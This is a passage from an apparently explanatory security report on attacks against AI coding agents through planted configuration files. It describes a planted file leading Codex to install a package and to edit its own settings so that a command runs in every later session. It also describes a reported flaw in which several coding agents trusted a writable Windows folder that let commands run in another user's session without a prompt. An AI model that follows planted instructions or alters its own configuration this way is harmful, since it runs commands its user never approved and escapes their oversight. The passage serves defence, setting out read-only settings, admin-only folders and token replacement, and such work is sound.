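Read-only settings can keep a bad instruction from having a lasting effect, though they don't stop an agent from following it. If Codex had been unable to edit its configuration, the planted file could still have led it to try to install a package in that session, but couldn't have added a command to all later sessions. As Mindgard explains, coding agents run with the user's permissions, so an agent can normally change any settings file that its user can. Protecting the settings would therefore require a separate account or a rule enforced by software that the agent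 doesn't control.

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *CVE-2026-35603*, found that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all trusted a Windows folder that any ordinary user could write to. On a shared computer, a configuration file placed there could run commands in another user's session, even an administrator's, without a prompt. The researchers, who work for the security company Cymulate, say that the vendors responded very differently and that Anthropic acted most responsibly. Allowing only administrators to write to the folder would block this attack without affecting how most people use the tools.

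Making settings read-only adds work when a developer wants to connect a new tool. For the online shop, that is probably a small burden on computers that can reach customers' data, because settings there should change rarely. If its developers find a planted file, they would also need to follow the researchers' advice, reported by Help Net Security, to delete the file and replace the login token, since a stolen token keeps working.
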